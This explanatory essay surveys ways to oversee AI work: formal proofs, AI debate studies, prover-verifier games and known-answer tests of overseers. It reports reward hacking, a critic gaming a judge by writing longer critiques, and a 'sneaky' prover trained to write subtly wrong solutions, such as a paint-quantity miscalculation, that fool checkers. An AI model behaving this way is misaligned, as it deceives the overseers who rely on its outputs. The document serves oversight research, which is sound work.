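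Experts sometimes rely on a formal proof they haven't checked. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that an AI proof of a favourite open problem was correct, noting that there was "supposedly" a Lean version. This is reasonable if someone reruns the check, which anyone with the files can do.

### Debate and critique

Most questions have no formal statement to prove. For these, researchers have tried debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a judge who couldn't find a mistake alone might recognise it once the opposing system points it out.

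The newest large experiment with human judges gives some support to this hope. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In a comparison condition, a single copy argued for one of the statements, true or false, and the person could question the copy.

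| What happened between the two answers | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, with the second question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, with answers combined by a confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The rises in the first and last rows were the only statistically significant changes. The single adviser made people more confident but no more accurate, which is the danger of judging an answer by one good argument for it.

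The benefit of debate is less certain than the 16-point rise suggests. Going by the percentages, only about 92 people judged ordinary debates and 80 questioned a single adviser. The debate group also started below 50%, so a debate that only made people guess again at random would have improved their accuracy. After the discussions, the two groups differed by about nine points, which could easily happen by chance with groups of that size.

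People were more often right when they felt confident after a debate, though. Across everyone who had read debates, Carro and colleagues found that 61% of judgments were correct, compared with 75% of those made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about a quarter of judgments were that confident. An overseer could accept those and send the rest for further checks, but a quarter of the accepted judgments would still be wrong.

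*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, to 70.1%, while advice from one side lowered it by 1.3 points. An opposing argument also seemed to help in Palod and colleagues' small study of two-sided explanations.

Whether debate helps seems to depend on what the debaters know that the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from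 wrong ones.

Oversight can also fail when the system is much more capable than its overseer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a comparison of oversight methods in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the system grew stronger.

A model that replaces the human judge can still be swayed by surface cues. In early trials for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge favoured longer critiques, so the critic learned to write longer and longer ones and soon won almost every debate. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, but a short critique can leave out explanation that the judge needs.

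In Carro and colleagues' study of AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but cut a small Gemma model's from 72.3% to 47.5%. When three copies of the same model discussed their verdicts after a debate, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Adding judges of the same kind may therefore increase agreement without adding independent evidence, as in Koriat's account of confidence.

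A critic can point to a suspicious step without arguing for the opposite answer, which gives the reader a smaller question to settle. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. The AI reported mistakes in five, including one co-written by Castillo-Ramirez, who confirmed all the reports. This shows the warnings were reliable, but not how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

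### Training answers to be checkable

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. It got more problems right, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

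Their alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two steps:

1. The researchers trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover to play two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it.

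The sneaky solutions from one round helped train the next verifier. The verifier became harder to fool, so the helpful prover had to write solutions that a weaker model could recognise as correct.

Over the rounds, human checkers also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. Half the solutions they saw were correct and half were wrong, so their accuracy wouldn't have risen if the text had only made them more willing to accept every solution.

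Sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch. Early ones contained obvious mistakes, such as 45 + 90 = 110. In a later one, about sharing the cost of paint, the prover divided 1,150 square feet by 400 and got 3.25 gallons, which it rounded up to four. The correct answer is 2.875, so three gallons would have been enough. A checker who follows the reasoning but doesn't redo the division will find nothing wrong. However, the evidence that people got worse at catching such errors is weak. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people judged the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected their judgments.

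The method also sacrifices some accuracy, which Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The final prover solved more problems than the original model but fewer than the one trained only for correct answers. The training also needs problems with known answers and a verifier whose computing power is not too far below the prover's. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked, but one with a ten-thousandth led to unstable training and poor solutions. A verifier that is too weak may be unable to check the work at all.

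Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose dividing the work between two models. One learns to solve problems as accurately as possible, and the other translates its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check, without changing the answers. This should avoid the loss of accuracy, but the weaker system then has to catch the solver's mistakes, however well the translator presents them.

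### Testing the overseer

All these methods rely on an overseer, either a person or a model, to accept or reject something, so it helps to know how often the overseer is wrong. An organisation can find out by mixing answers it already knows to be right or wrong into the overseer's ordinary work. The share of known wrong answers that the overseer accepts is an estimate of the false acceptance rate.

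Kirchner and colleagues' study came close to such a test. They collected 15,983 judgments from 75 people on solutions with known answers, and excluded four people who did no better than guessing. They wanted to measure how easy the solutions were to judge, but an employer could use the same method to find which reviewers or subjects need more support.

Suppose an overseer accepts 10 of 50 known wrong answers. The estimated false acceptance rate is 20%, but chance could have made it too high or too low. The usual formula for the margin of error, at 95% confidence, is:

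margin = 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of wrong answers)

For a rate of 20% measured on 50 wrong answers, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. The table shows how the margin shrinks as the test grows.

| Known wrong answers | Accepted | Likely range for the false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 4% to 36% |
| 50 | 10 | 9% to 31% |
| 100 | 20 | 12% to 28% |
| 250 | 50 | 15% to 25% |
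| 1,000 | 200 | 17.5% to 22.5% |

About 250 wrong answers are enough to estimate an overseer's false acceptance rate with a margin of error of five percentage points. The test also needs right answers, because an overseer who rejected everything would have a false acceptance rate of zero. Checking 250 of each at ten minutes per answer would take about 83 hours. An organisation could spread this over a year of ordinary work, but would need ten times as many answers to get equally precise estimates for ten separate subjects.

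Smaller tests can still reveal serious problems. If an overseer catches all of 60 known wrong answers, the false acceptance rate is probably below 5%, and an overseer who misses half of them clearly needs help. But to detect reliably that a new system has raised the rate from 20% to 30%, the organisation would need about 290 known wrong answers from each system, old and new.

The planted answers have to resemble real ones. Overseers who recognise them may check them more carefully than usual. If the errors are cruder than the system's own, the test will overstate how well the overseer catches errors. An overseer might catch every sum like 45 + 90 = 110 and still approve the four gallons of paint. Subtler errors could come from a model trained in the sneaky role, or from a record of mistakes found after someone had approved them.

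The hardest errors to plant are those that nobody can yet recognise. Machine-checked proofs could help in mathematics, because they provide difficult results that are known to be correct. A tester could write out such a proof in the ordinary way, change one step so that it no longer follows, and give it to overseers. Few other fields have such a reliable source of difficult answers.

### Which checks suit which tasks

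| Check | Tasks it suits | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Mathematics, and programs with an exact specification | Whether the formal statement says what was meant |
| Debate or critique | Questions on which a critic can point to a mistake or missing evidence | Whether the objection is right |
| Training for checkability | Problems with many known answers to train on | Whether each solution is correct |
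| Known-answer tests | Repeated reviews of similar work | Whether the planted answers resemble real ones |

The checks can also support one another. For example, a critic can look for differences between a theorem and its formal version, and a known-answer test can measure whether debate makes an overseer accept wrong answers less often.

Open-ended decisions are harder to check. Suppose an AI system recommends that a laboratory pursue one research project for the next year and drop another. Nobody can formally define which project is better, and there is no answer key. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* lists open-ended research and trade-offs between values among the tasks that most need methods such as debate, but its experiments used mathematics problems so that the researchers could measure accuracy. Carro and colleagues likewise used factual statements, and they warn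 that their results may not carry over to complex tasks.

An overseer can still check the parts of the recommendation that have right answers, such as budget figures and past results. A critic can look for facts that the system left out, because a selection of true facts can mislead. The system can also predict what each project will achieve by, say, June, and the overseer can later compare those predictions with what happened. This takes time, and one decision is weak evidence because a good choice can turn out badly, but a record of many predictions would be informative.

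The overseer then has to weigh these facts against one another, and a persuasive recommendation can still influence that step. Judging each claim's truth at first reading and using wording that matches the system's confidence may both help, but neither shows how much weight each fact should get.

Mathematicians face the same difficulty when they choose what to work on. A Lean certificate can show that a theorem is true, but not that it was worth proving or where it might lead. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should also give people insight and understanding. That is too strict a condition for believing a theorem, since a certificate for the right statement is enough. But someone choosing the next problem may need to know why the proof works, and feeling that they understand it is not a reliable sign that they do.
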